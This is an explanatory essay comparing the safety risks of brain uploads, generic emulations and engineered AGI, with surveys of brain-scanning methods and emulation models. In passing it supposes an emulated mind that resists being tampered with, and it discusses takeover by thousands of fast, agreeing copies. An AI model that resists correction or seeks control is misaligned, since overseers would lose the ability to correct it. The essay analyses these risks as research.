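# Uploading, generic brain emulation and AGI built from scratch: how their risks differ

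## What are the routes, and which risks are being compared?

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. A successful emulation of a human brain would be a human-level artificial mind, which makes the proposal comparable to projects that aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in most or all kinds of thinking. Writers on AI safety have asked for more than a decade whether a mind derived from a brain would be less dangerous than one designed by engineers. The answer depends on which kind of brain-derived mind and which danger they mean, and the literature is often imprecise about both.

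No emulation of a human brain exists. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) places human work at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. Researchers had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Work on animals is further along. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a self-published preprint, describes a fruit-fly demonstration in March 2026 by the company Eon Systems, whose next declared targets are mouse and human brains. Claims about the risks of human emulations are therefore arguments and estimates that nobody has yet been able to check.

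Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by whatever means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a large language model trained on a person's diary, which may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A chatbot that sounds like a dead relative is therefore a simulation rather than a poor upload, and safety arguments about uploads do not carry over to it.

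### Five routes

Suppose a dying woman lets technicians preserve her brain. They cut it into very thin slices and image them under microscopes. Software traces the connections between the neurons, and modellers combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, then run the combined model on a large computer. This is an upload by destructive scan, roughly as Bostrom (2014) describes it in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. An upload is an emulation of one particular person. The original person, here the woman, does not survive the scan.

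When someone is uploaded by non-destructive scan, the person goes home afterwards, and both the person and the uploaded program remember arriving for the appointment. No existing scanner that leaves a living brain working can capture nearly enough detail for this. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, hopes that nanoscale probes inside the brain will make it possible, but they were still undeveloped when he wrote.

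A generic emulation models a human brain without copying any particular person's. A laboratory might combine scans from a dozen donors with general knowledge of human brains from neuroscience to build a model that perceives, learns and reacts as people do but has none of the donors' memories.

Brain-inspired AGI, which much of the literature calls neuromorphic AGI, borrows less from the brain. For example, engineers might discover the rule the cortex uses to adjust its synapses and build it into a machine they otherwise designed themselves. AGI built from scratch, or de novo AGI, isn't modeled on a brain. A far more capable descendant of today's language models would be an example.

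The border between brain-inspired AGI and AGI built from scratch is blurred. Bostrom notes that the brain is already known to be a neural network, to learn through reinforcement (reward and penalty) and to process perceptions in a hierarchy, and machine learning has long used all of these. He contrasted neuromorphic AI with a mathematical, "top-down" approach, in which programmers would work from first principles and might prove theorems about how their system will behave. Eth's category of de novo AGI is wider and includes extensions of existing machine learning. A very large trained network therefore counts as "from scratch" for Eth, but it offers little of the understanding that made Bostrom prefer the top-down approach. A claim that de novo AGI would be cleaner than brain-like AGI may therefore hold for one meaning and not the other.

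### Three choices behind them

The five routes come out of three separate decisions.

| Route | Whose brain supplies the structure? | What happens to parts nobody could measure? | Does the original survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload, destructive scan | One person's | General neuroscience or training fills them in | No |
| Upload, non-destructive scan | One person's | General neuroscience or training fills them in | Yes |
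| Generic emulation | Several people's | General neuroscience or training fills them in, probably more of them | There is no single original |
| Brain-inspired AGI | Nobody's, only some principles | Engineers design or train nearly everything | There is no original |
| AGI built from scratch | Nobody's | Engineers design or train everything | There is no original |

The choice between measuring and training is separate from the choice of route, so it is easy to overlook. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that without recordings of a brain's activity, modellers have to infer how its neurons behave from structure alone, which leaves much about the model undetermined. Machine learning can fill in the missing values by adjusting them until the model's behaviour looks right. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the two extremes as separate research programmes.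 One would train models on brain activity and behaviour and give them virtual bodies, while the other would build detailed biophysical models from measured wiring and activity. An upload could fall anywhere between these. If training has set most of its values, it has begun to resemble the diary model, regardless of whose brain was scanned.

Whether the original person survives the scan affects that person more than it affects the software. A destructive scan and a non-destructive one would produce the same software if they collected the same data, so the distinction matters for the software only to the extent that the two kinds of scan can collect different data.

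### How the generic route went missing

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom note that people often call emulation "uploading", and they introduce the basic idea as scanning "a particular brain". Many later writers use the two words interchangeably. For instance, *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) treats whole brain emulation as producing an exact replica of somebody's personality, then discusses who should go first, a question that makes no sense for a generic emulation.

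Sandberg and Bostrom rank success at brain emulation in levels. At level 4, the "species generic brain emulation", the model shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity. At level 5, the "individual brain emulation", it is more like the brain that was scanned than like any other, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. An attempted upload could evidently reach level 4 and stop there, producing a working human mind that does not preserve the person scanned. Yet Sandberg and Bostrom do not call a model of an animal a "true emulation" if it is based on data about the species rather than an individual. They treat a generic mind as a possible partial success at copying someone, and hardly as a goal in itself.

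More recent definitions leave room for generic brain emulation. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires a minimal brain emulation to cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate connectome (a map of the neurons and the synapses between them), distinguish cell types, represent each neuron at least as a simple spiking unit, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. It does not require the emulation to have a particular person's memories or character.

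The safety literature has mostly not followed. Eth discusses the generic route in one sentence, writing that it "sits somewhere between" brain-inspired AGI and uploading and suggesting that readers can infer its properties from those two. The inference fails because Eth considers brain-inspired AGI the least safe kind and uploads probably the safest, so something between them could have almost any level of safety. The main reason to trust an upload is that it would inherit the values of a person others already know, and a generic emulation has no such person to inherit values from.

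### The risks

Unwanted goals are goals that a system pursues but that its makers, or people in general, would reject. With AGI built from scratch, the difficulty is specifying the right goals. Eth asks how anyone would define fairness or happiness in terms a machine could use. An upload would start with a person's goals, so its makers would not have to specify them, but it would also have that person's faults. Mineault and colleagues note that humans wage war and favour their own group.

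Opacity means that nobody can work out from a system's internals why it acts as it does or what it will do next. Emulation is opaque almost by design. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it an advantage that emulation needs little understanding of the whole system, so researchers might know every component and interaction without understanding how they produce intelligence. Eth replies that psychology and psychiatry would help to screen an emulated human for antisocial tendencies, whereas no existing discipline does this for an alien design. Eth's reply is fair if the emulation is accurate enough for human psychology to apply.

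A mind that runs as software can be copied quickly and sped up. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than biological people, and sometimes a million times faster. The first emulations could well be slow, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need one to three petabytes of memory and about 10^19 arithmetic operations a second, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than biological brains if computing power is the bottleneck. Hardware would also limit how many copies could run at once.

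Self-improvement differs from speed because a faster copy is still the same mind, while a system that repeatedly rewrites its own design to become more capable may not be. Eth notes that every modification carries some risk of changing the system's values. He also distinguishes this process, the "takeoff", from takeover, in which one or more systems gain control of human affairs and people cannot get it back. He thinks the first upload is unlikely to manage a takeover, since none of the seven billion human-level minds already in the world had done so. That comparison works for one upload running at ordinary speed, but it is much weaker for ten thousand fast copies of one person who agree with each other, because no human conspirator has had that advantage.

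An owner can misuse a system that works correctly, because the harm comes from what the owner wants it to do. The owner of an emulation also has power over the mind itself. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival, raises the worry that an uploaded person's mind would run on an operating system controlled by someone who doesn't have that person's interests at heart.

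One risk is harm to the emulated mind. In a thought experiment from *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), a fictional company gets "Emma the Emulation" to work by repeatedly adjusting the connectome and other settings and observing the results. If Emma can suffer, each bad setting may hurt someone. Whether she can is an open question. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that a working emulation need not be conscious unless one accepts functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Nor would a conscious emulation necessarily be the same person as the original. The risk to Emma would remain if she were a generic emulation, because the capacity to suffer does not obviously require being a copy of a particular person.

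Finally, spillover is the use of knowledge or tools from emulation research to build non-human AI. Sandberg and Bostrom mention this possibility as a benefit, since an efficient simulation of the cortex's small circuits and learning rules might serve as a general learning system.

### The finished system and the road to it

Spillover can do harm even if no human emulation ever runs, so the risk of a finished system has to be assessed separately from the risk of the research that leads to it. Eth believes that a correctly built upload would be generally safe, but also that pursuing uploads might produce brain-inspired AGI first, which he regards as a particularly unfortunate outcome. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of them would be quite bad, and that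 a research programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in the bad range. Someone who accepts every claim about the good character of uploads could therefore still oppose the research.

Some risks belong both to the research and to the systems it produces. Bostrom thinks the technology will probably produce a cruder emulation, "a distorted human-ish mind", before it can preserve a person's beliefs, desires and personality. That emulation would be a step in the research, but it would also be a running system with its own goals and possibly an interest in not being tampered with. We can learn little about it from arguments about a perfect upload.

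Developers are already working on AGI built from scratch. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), specialists note that machine learning systems exist and are in active development, and they do not expect whole brain emulations soon, if ever. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. In practice, then, a decision about emulation research is about what to add to AI development that is going ahead anyway.

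### From the roadmap to the present

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford. It treated emulation as an engineering problem of scanning, interpretation and simulation, called it "only a theoretical technology", and left ethics, identity and social consequences for later meetings. The best-known version of the safety comparison is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, the book considers three supposed advantages of emulations over other AI: people understand their performance better, they would inherit human values, and they might bring a slower take-off. The book gives reasons to doubt each of them, and adds the danger that work on emulation will yield neuromorphic AI instead. Eth's 2017 paper is a reply that is more hopeful about uploads.

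The 2025 report reassessed the engineering with far more data than the roadmap had. Zanichelli and colleagues mention easier alignment with human values in a single sentence, as a motive some people have for the work, and expressly leave out ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality. So the fullest technical survey does not discuss safety, while much of the safety debate still relies on a picture of emulation from 2008 and 2014. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, calls the safety case for emulation weak, arguing that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than other AI and would make an uncompetitive starting point for superintelligence.

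## How would a particular brain be copied, and does it matter if the scan destroys it?

Uploading a person requires a map of their synapses, and every instrument that can map synapses in more than a tiny volume of brain works on dead tissue. The finest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers therefore want scans with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how laboratories image animal brains and small samples of human brain at this resolution. Scanning a person's whole brain would follow the same basic steps.

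### From a dead brain to a wiring diagram

Preservation has to start quickly, because cells break down once blood stops flowing. With laboratory animals, technicians pump fixative through the brain's blood vessels as they kill the animal. Teams preserving human brains have to wait for a declaration of death. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, the 22 respondents estimated when a cooled brain would have a 50% chance of having decayed too far for any future technology to trace 95% of its synapses to the right cells. Most chose a time between three hours and five days after the heart stops. These are guesses, though several respondents based theirs on the same electron-microscope study of decaying rat brains.

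The next step depends on the microscope. For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal so that cell membranes stand out. They then either cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and photograph each one, or repeatedly photograph the face of a block and shave off a thin layer. For expansion microscopy, they cut thicker slices and soak them in a gel that swells in water, repeating the treatment until the tissue is perhaps 16 to 24 times as large in each direction. At sixteenfold expansion, a detail 20 nanometres wide becomes 320 nanometres wide, which an ordinary light microscope can resolve. A whole human brain expanded this much would fill nearly five cubic metres.

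Software then has to line up the images and follow each neuron from one to the next. If the images are 20 nanometres apart, a nerve fibre one millimetre long runs through 50,000 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues cite alignment software that misaligns as few as 0.06% of image pairs. At that rate, the fibre would cross about 30 misalignments, and some human fibres are much longer, running from the motor cortex to the lower spine. A misalignment can make the software split one neuron into two or merge two into one.

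People correct these mistakes by hand, and this proofreading has been the most expensive step. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they checked. Checking the 86 billion neurons in a human brain that way would take about 300 billion hours. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by a co-author of the 2025 report, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading.

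The essay argues that recent advances could cut the cost of mapping a mouse brain to about $100 million and the time to five years. One of them is PATHFINDER, a Google tool that proofreads about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a human brain would still take about 18 billion hours. Another advance is a set of protein "barcodes" from the nonprofit E11 Bio, which let software recognise that two fragments belong to the same neuron even if it can't follow the fibre between them.

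Barcoding uses a virus to carry the genes for marker proteins into living neurons, which then make the proteins. Anyone who wanted a barcoded scan for uploading would therefore need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying, and the method can't help with a brain already in storage. One virus that Zanichelli and colleagues mention reaches 5–20% of the brain's cells when injected into the bloodstream.

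Even a perfect map shows only how the synapses were arranged at death, not the rules by which they would have kept changing.

### Shape and chemistry

An electron microscope shows the shape of cells in great detail but very little of their chemistry. It can show that a synapse exists and how big it is, but mostly not which receptor proteins it has or which ion channels line the membrane. Those receptors and channels help determine how strongly the synapse acts and how readily the neuron fires. Electron images also tend to miss gap junctions, the tiny channels through which some cells pass current directly to each other.

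Expansion microscopy leaves the proteins in place, so researchers can attach coloured antibodies to specific ones. A team using a method called LICONN on mouse cortex and hippocampus labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and another that marks gap junctions. The labels and the anatomy appear in the same image. Other groups have shown more than 20 proteins in one specimen by staining it repeatedly.

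The advantage is limited because researchers have to choose which proteins to stain. Studies of the mouse brain have found 500 to 850 different peptides alone, and nobody knows which molecules an emulation could safely ignore. The LICONN team also trained a neural network to use the anatomy to predict where certain proteins are, which would save rounds of staining. An upload built that way would contain predictions in place of measurements for those proteins. Expansion can also distort tissue, and no one has tried it on anything close to the scale of a human brain.

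### How many microscopes would it take?

The 2026 memo that calls the safety case for emulation weak also estimates the scanning effort. It appeared on the forum LessWrong, and an AI model helped write it and produced most of the appendices. The estimate's inputs are therefore worth checking against the 2025 report.

The memo estimates that imaging a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. This is based on LICONN, which imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running nonstop would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, which gives about 890,000 microscope-years before rounding.

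This part is accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same volume and time, and their other figures are consistent with both. At LICONN's voxel size, 0.001 cubic millimetres contains about 410 billion voxels, which take a little under seven hours to image at the reported speed of 17 million voxels a second.

The memo's next estimate assumes a faster microscope, ExA-SPIM, which records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times LICONN's rate. Dividing 890,000 microscope-years by 56 gives about 16,000. This step is much less reliable, because ExA-SPIM reaches that speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth, in tissue expanded fourfold. Zanichelli and colleagues call this resolution far from sufficient for tracing every neuron.

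The figure of 16,000 assumes a machine that nobody has built. Without the expansion, ExA-SPIM's optics resolve only about 1,000 nanometres sideways. To see 20-nanometre details with the same lens, technicians would have to swell the tissue fiftyfold, and Zanichelli and colleagues list 40- to 50-fold expansion of adult mouse brain as a project for someone to attempt. A sharper lens is in development, but its designers aim for 50 to 150 nanometres.

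| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain |
|---|---|
| Expansion microscopy, LICONN's actual speed | About 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, LICONN's resolution at ExA-SPIM's speed | About 16,000 |
| Electron microscopy, scaled up from a projection for a mouse | About 190,000 |
| Electron microscopy, 30,000 microscopes for a decade | 300,000 |

The memo describes 20 electron microscopes scanning a mouse brain in about four years as though this had already happened, but it was a projection, and no one has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. Scaling the projection up to a human brain still gives 190,000 microscope-years. A separate estimate cited by Zanichelli and colleagues is of the same order, at 30,000 electron microscopes for ten years, or 300,000 microscope-years.

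The cost is harder to estimate. An ExA-SPIM system costs $175,000 to $250,000, so the 16,000 needed for a one-year scan would cost $2.8–4 billion. Scaling up Asimov Press's figure of $100 million for a mouse brain by volume gives roughly $250 billion for a human brain. That figure covers the whole mapping effort and assumes no savings from working at a larger scale. A claim that a human scan would cost "a few billion" covers only the microscopes, which don't exist yet.

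The images would also need to be stored. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2–2.8 zettabytes of raw data, but their web edition gives half that, 1–1.4 zettabytes, which corresponds to storing each voxel in one byte instead of two. The world's total digital storage in 2025 was around 16 zettabytes. Compression could shrink the images by a factor of up to 128 without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce even the larger estimate to about 20 exabytes. A large technology company could store that much.

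### Why a living brain resists

Functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen from outside the head, can cover a whole living brain, but its sharpest images resolve about half a millimetre. The memo's figure of 100 micrometres is too fine for fMRI; Zanichelli and colleagues give it for ultrasound imaging of blood flow. A voxel half a millimetre wide blends the activity of hundreds or thousands of neurons and is about 25,000 times too wide to show a 20-nanometre detail.

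Light microscopy offers finer resolution but can't image as deep. Two-photon microscopes, which excite fluorescent molecules with pairs of low-energy photons, can resolve details about 0.5 to 1 micrometre across, but brain tissue scatters the light, so they stop working at a depth of 600 to 800 micrometres. Three-photon microscopes heat the tissue more and reach at most 1.3 millimetres, while an adult human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Researchers also have to open a window in the skull and, in most cases, genetically alter the neurons so that they glow.

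Even a scanner that could detect everything in the brain would have to get the information out. To do so in one day, it would have to extract more than 90 billion bits a second, assuming a petabyte of data, the low end of the estimate for a human-scale model's memory. A fibre-optic cable can easily carry that much, but inside the head, light, sound or electric current would have to carry it through living tissue without damaging it. According to the memo, no known channel could do this. The argument is plausible but not a proof, since it covers only the channels people have thought of. Scanning slowly wouldn't help much, because synapses change within minutes and a scan spread over a year would blend many different states of the same brain.

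Implants avoid the problem of depth. "Neural dust" is a proposal to scatter tiny sensors through the brain and use ultrasound to power and read them. Researchers have made early versions work in the nerves and muscles of rodents. The sensors would be 50 to 100 micrometres across. If there were one for each neuron, and each were a cube 50 micrometres wide, they would take up almost 11 litres, about nine times the volume of the brain. Cubes one micrometre wide would take up less than a tenth of a millilitre. Sensors that monitor every neuron in a living person would therefore have to be far smaller than neural dust.

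### Does emulation need nanoscale probes?

Eth thinks emulation is unlikely to succeed without such tiny probes. He thinks they are needed more for learning what living synapses do than for scanning the volunteer. Neurons compute within their cell bodies, axons and dendrites as well as through the spikes they send one another. They exchange about 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common signalling chemicals. Nearby fibres affect each other through electric fields, and glial cells, which don't send electrical impulses, also influence the signals.

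Much of this happens at the scale of nanometres, where existing tools fall short. A destructive scan shows structure but no activity, MRI is too coarse, and a glass electrode can record from only a few cells. Eth argues that experiments on neurons in a dish may not fill the gap, because biological systems can behave quite differently outside the body. He concludes that researchers will probably have to observe very large numbers of synapses at work inside living brains.

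Sandberg and Bostrom took the opposite view in their 2008 roadmap. According to Eth, they proposed using many automated microscopes to map preserved brains in parallel, and laboratory experiments on neurons to supply what the maps can't show. Modellers would build a model from both and use its failures to choose the next experiments.

Developments since 2017 support Sandberg and Bostrom on one point. Expansion microscopy can now show some of the synaptic machinery in preserved tissue, so a destructive scan could capture some of the subcellular detail that Eth worried it would miss. But nobody can yet reliably predict a neuron's behavior from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning this relationship in worms, flies and young zebrafish, then applying it to larger brains. These animals are small enough that researchers can record a large part of the nervous system under a microscope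 while the animal is alive, then map the same animal after death.

This approach needs living animal brains, but no living human brains or nanoscale probes. It will work only if a relationship learned in a fish also holds for human neurons. Researchers can partly test this on surgically removed human tissue, which survives long enough for electrical recordings, although Eth would point out that a slice of tissue differs from an intact brain. His argument is hardest to answer for slow chemical signals. Fluorescent sensors exist for only a small fraction of the brain's signalling peptides, and neither a wiring map nor a spike recording shows what the peptides are doing.

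The two positions also disagree less about destructive scanning than they seem to. If Eth is right, researchers could put probes into some brains to learn how synapses work in general, then scan the volunteer's brain destructively and apply that knowledge. A non-destructive upload would be much harder, because the probes would have to read the volunteer's own synapses throughout the brain. Someone can therefore accept Eth's whole case for probes, including his recommendation to prioritize research on them for safety reasons, and still expect every early upload to come from a dead brain.

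### Replacing neurons one at a time

Philosophers have long discussed a third way to turn a person into a machine. The person could stay awake while surgeons or tiny robots replaced their neurons one at a time with artificial devices that responded to their neighbours exactly as the old neurons did, until no biological neurons remained.

Gradually replacing the brain's neurons with artificial devices is probably the hardest route. Someone would have to measure each neuron in the living brain before replacing it. The device would then have to imitate that neuron from the moment it was connected, including its chemical signals and the way it learns. At one neuron a second, replacing all 86 billion would take more than 2,700 years. Finishing in ten years would mean replacing about 270 every second.

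Gradual replacement would share some safety features with each kind of scan. The team could stop if the person began to behave strangely while most of the brain was still biological. At the end, though, no original would be left to compare with the result. Small changes could also build up unnoticed, because the person, the family and the doctors would all be getting used to them. How much danger the result posed to others would depend heavily on whether anyone could read the state of the devices from outside. If so, the result could be copied like any other upload. Otherwise, there would be one artificial brain in one skull, and most worries about fast copies wouldn't arise.

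### Do equal data make equally dangerous uploads?

If a destructive and a non-destructive scan collect the same data, they yield the same software. A single run of the finished program on the same inputs therefore poses the same risk to other people, nearly by definition, whichever scan was used. Most of the differences between the two kinds of scan arise before that run or in the circumstances surrounding it.

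An upload's inputs would soon differ depending on whether the original survived the scan. If the original died, the upload is the only one left to claim their name, home and marriage, whereas an upload whose original is alive will learn that someone else has them. That might make the upload resentful, but it might also be steadying, since the original could talk to the upload and vouch for it to others. There is no evidence about which is more likely.

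Destructive and non-destructive scans would rarely provide equal data. A non-destructive scan could be combined with recordings of the same brain's activity from before and after the scan, while a destructive one could use only earlier recordings. The MICrONS project recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over almost 20 hours, then killed the mouse and mapped the same piece of cortex with electron microscopes. A human volunteer could likewise undergo months of fMRI recording before death, though at far lower resolution. But if the modellers later discovered that they lacked a measurement, they couldn't go back and record it.

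That limitation matters most when something has gone wrong, for example if the team finds that it missed an important protein or that the gel distorted part of the brain. With some destructive methods, technicians can keep the thin sections on tape or a silicon wafer, then stain them again and re-image selected regions. Methods that shave away the face of a block don't allow this, because they destroy each layer as they go. Neither kind of method can recover a structure that had decayed before the fixative reached it, or anything about how the living brain behaved.

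A failed destructive scan is first a loss for the person scanned, but it could also endanger others. If the original is still alive, the team can delete a bad scan and start again. After a destructive scan, a flawed file may be all that is left of the person, so the family and the company will have strong reasons to run it anyway and let machine learning fill the gaps. They may then create a damaged mind that a team able to rescan would have deleted. A rule against running scans that fail a quality check would help, provided that someone sets the threshold before the volunteer dies.

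A living original also makes it easier to test the upload. Investigators could ask both the same new questions, including some about memories that only the original could confirm, and give both the same difficult moral choices or tedious task. They would first have to measure how much the original's answers vary from day to day, or they would mistake ordinary inconsistency for a copying error. The comparison becomes less useful over time because the upload and the original begin to have different experiences as soon as the scan ends.

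A destructive project could keep some of this advantage. The volunteer could spend weeks answering questions before the scan, with some of the answers sealed. But investigators could use only the questions somebody thought of in time, and if the upload gave an unexpected answer, they couldn't ask the original person about it. I would guess this is the largest safety difference for a first upload, and it gets less attention than whether the original survives.

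A destructive scan also limits who would volunteer. Few healthy people would agree to die for a first attempt, so early candidates would mostly be the terminally ill, people already preserved, and those convinced that they would wake up as the upload. None of these groups was selected for good character, and investigators can't interview people who are already preserved. Respondents in *Practitioner forecasts* gave, on average, a 62% chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025. A non-destructive scan would let a project choose from nearly everyone and reject candidates after long observation.

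The same convenience creates the main danger of non-destructive scanning. A destructive scan leaves a corpse and, on current estimates, ties up thousands of microscopes, so it would be hard to hide or to do often. A quick scanner that left no trace could copy a patient during a routine appointment without consent. A government could copy prisoners, and a company could make a scan a condition of employment. The upload would also know the copied person's passwords and secrets, and could impersonate them.

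How serious this risk is depends on the scanner, since one that needed probes throughout the brain would be harder to use in secret than one that worked from across a room. Destructive scanning also carries this risk, because whoever controls a stored brain could scan it decades later without asking anybody. Neither kind of scan limits how often someone can run the resulting file. Cheap non-destructive scanning would mainly increase how many people's minds could be copied and how many organisations could copy them.

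A non-destructive scan would be safer for everybody in a single, carefully supervised upload, because the team could check its work and try again. But if many organisations owned scanners, destructive scanning would offer some protection because it is expensive and hard to hide. Non-destructive scanning would remove that protection, and it would also weaken if destructive scans became cheap.

### Would the original survive as the upload?

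It is unclear whether the person whose brain is scanned would survive as the upload. The philosopher David Chalmers describes two conflicting intuitions. If a scan leaves the original alive, the upload seems to be somebody else, and it is hard to see how killing the original would change that. Yet if artificial neurons replaced biological ones a few at a time, no single replacement would seem to end the person's life, which suggests that the machine at the end is still the same person. Chalmers regards gradual replacement as the safest form of uploading for someone who wants to survive.

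Opinion is divided on whether emulation would be genuine revival. In *Practitioner forecasts*, 16 of the 22 respondents at least leaned towards thinking it would be, and five leaned the other way or firmly rejected the idea. *Practitioner forecasts* warns that people who work in biostasis are likely to be unusually optimistic about it. It also cites a poll by Bourget and Chalmers that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact copy elsewhere. About 40% of the philosophers called this death and 35% called it survival.

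Asking the upload wouldn't settle whether the person had survived. One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone who expected to survive would say it had, simply because it would share that person's beliefs. The same respondent expected an emulation of a sceptic to be distressed on learning that it was an emulation.

The dispute changes what a volunteer risks. If the pessimists are right, a perfect destructive scan kills a healthy person, even if the upload is happy, while a person with a few days to live loses only those days. The dispute doesn't change what the software can do to anybody else, because an upload that wrongly believes it is the original will act just as it would if the belief were true. Other people have more reason to care about what the upload believes, because a mind convinced that it is an impostor, or that its makers killed the person it remembers being,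 may be harder to live with than one that thinks it has survived.

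## How could an emulation be built without copying a particular person?

The builders of a generic emulation can take each part from whichever brain or experiment offers the best data, so they need no volunteer to copy. Scans of donated brains would supply the wiring. Atlases that sort neurons into types by shape, active genes and electrical behaviour would show what kind of cell each scanned neuron is. Modellers would use laboratory recordings from living tissue to build a mathematical model of each type, and software would copy that model to every neuron of the type. They would then infer the remaining details, including the strength of most synapses, or set them by training.

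The first complete wiring diagram of an animal, which shows the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, was already generic. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, researchers pieced it together from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. This was possible because these worms have nearly the same neurons in nearly the same places, although some synapses differ even between genetically identical animals.

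Human brains don't match neuron for neuron, so modellers can't combine a dozen of them neuron by neuron. They could borrow one donor's wiring and take everything else from other sources. Such a model might keep traces of the donor's memories, to the extent that wiring alone stores them. They could instead measure statistical rules in many brains, such as how often one type of neuron connects to another at a given distance, and generate new wiring from those rules. A brain generated this way would have learned nothing, not even a language, so someone would have to teach it. For it to learn, its makers would also need accurate update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change over minutes to days as a brain learns.

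### Building upwards from the cells

The Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, used software to generate the wiring of its simulated brain tissue. Researchers recorded from a sample of neurons in the cortex of young rats and traced their shapes. The software then packed varied copies of these cells into a virtual block of tissue, placed synapses where their branches came close together, and removed synapses until the numbers matched biological measurements. In 2015 the project published a model of about 31,000 neurons, representing roughly 0.3 cubic millimetres of cortex. Its largest rat models reached 4.2 million neurons, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. That is about 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain.

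Blue Brain's founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its direction in an open letter the following year, and the project increasingly focused on software, computing and shared data. It ended in 2023 without emulating even a whole mouse brain. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but concedes that several original goals were harder to reach than expected.

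Part of the difficulty was that the modellers had to guess the wiring, since the largest piece of rodent brain anyone has imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre. Building upwards also makes mistakes hard to find, because if the finished block behaves oddly, any of thousands of measurements and guesses could be responsible.

Computing power doesn't solve this. The mathematician Jianfeng Feng and his team have simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,012 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to produce five minutes of activity. They used an MRI scan of Feng's brain to guide the density and connections of the neurons, so the model reflects his brain at the scale of millimetres but is generic at finer scales. The team converted the model's spikes into a predicted fMRI signal, which correlated moderately with Feng's real one. That signal is so coarse that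 a great many different networks could have predicted it equally well.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Modellers of the fruit fly can work from a map of its wiring instead of guessing. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model of 127,400 neurons, built from a map of one female fly's brain.

| Ingredient | Where it came from |
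|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Measured, from electron-microscope images |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Predicted, by software that guesses each synapse's transmitter from the images |
| Firing threshold, leakage and delays | Assumed to be the same for every neuron, with values from earlier fly studies |
| Activity at rest | Assumed to be zero |
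| Strength of a single synapse | Tuned, as one number for the whole brain |

Each model neuron has a voltage *v*, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an incoming signal *g*. When a neighbour fires, *g* jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells, upwards if the neighbour is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. Between jumps, both quantities follow simple rules:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 ms  and  dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

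The neuron fires when *v* reaches −45 millivolts and then resets. About 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire under these equations. The team chose the value 0.275 so that a moderate sugar signal would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, at about 80% of its maximum rate.

The team then tested many of the model's predictions in live flies. The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The team altered flies so that light would switch on one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about four. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, although predicting no movement for every type would have been right about 92.

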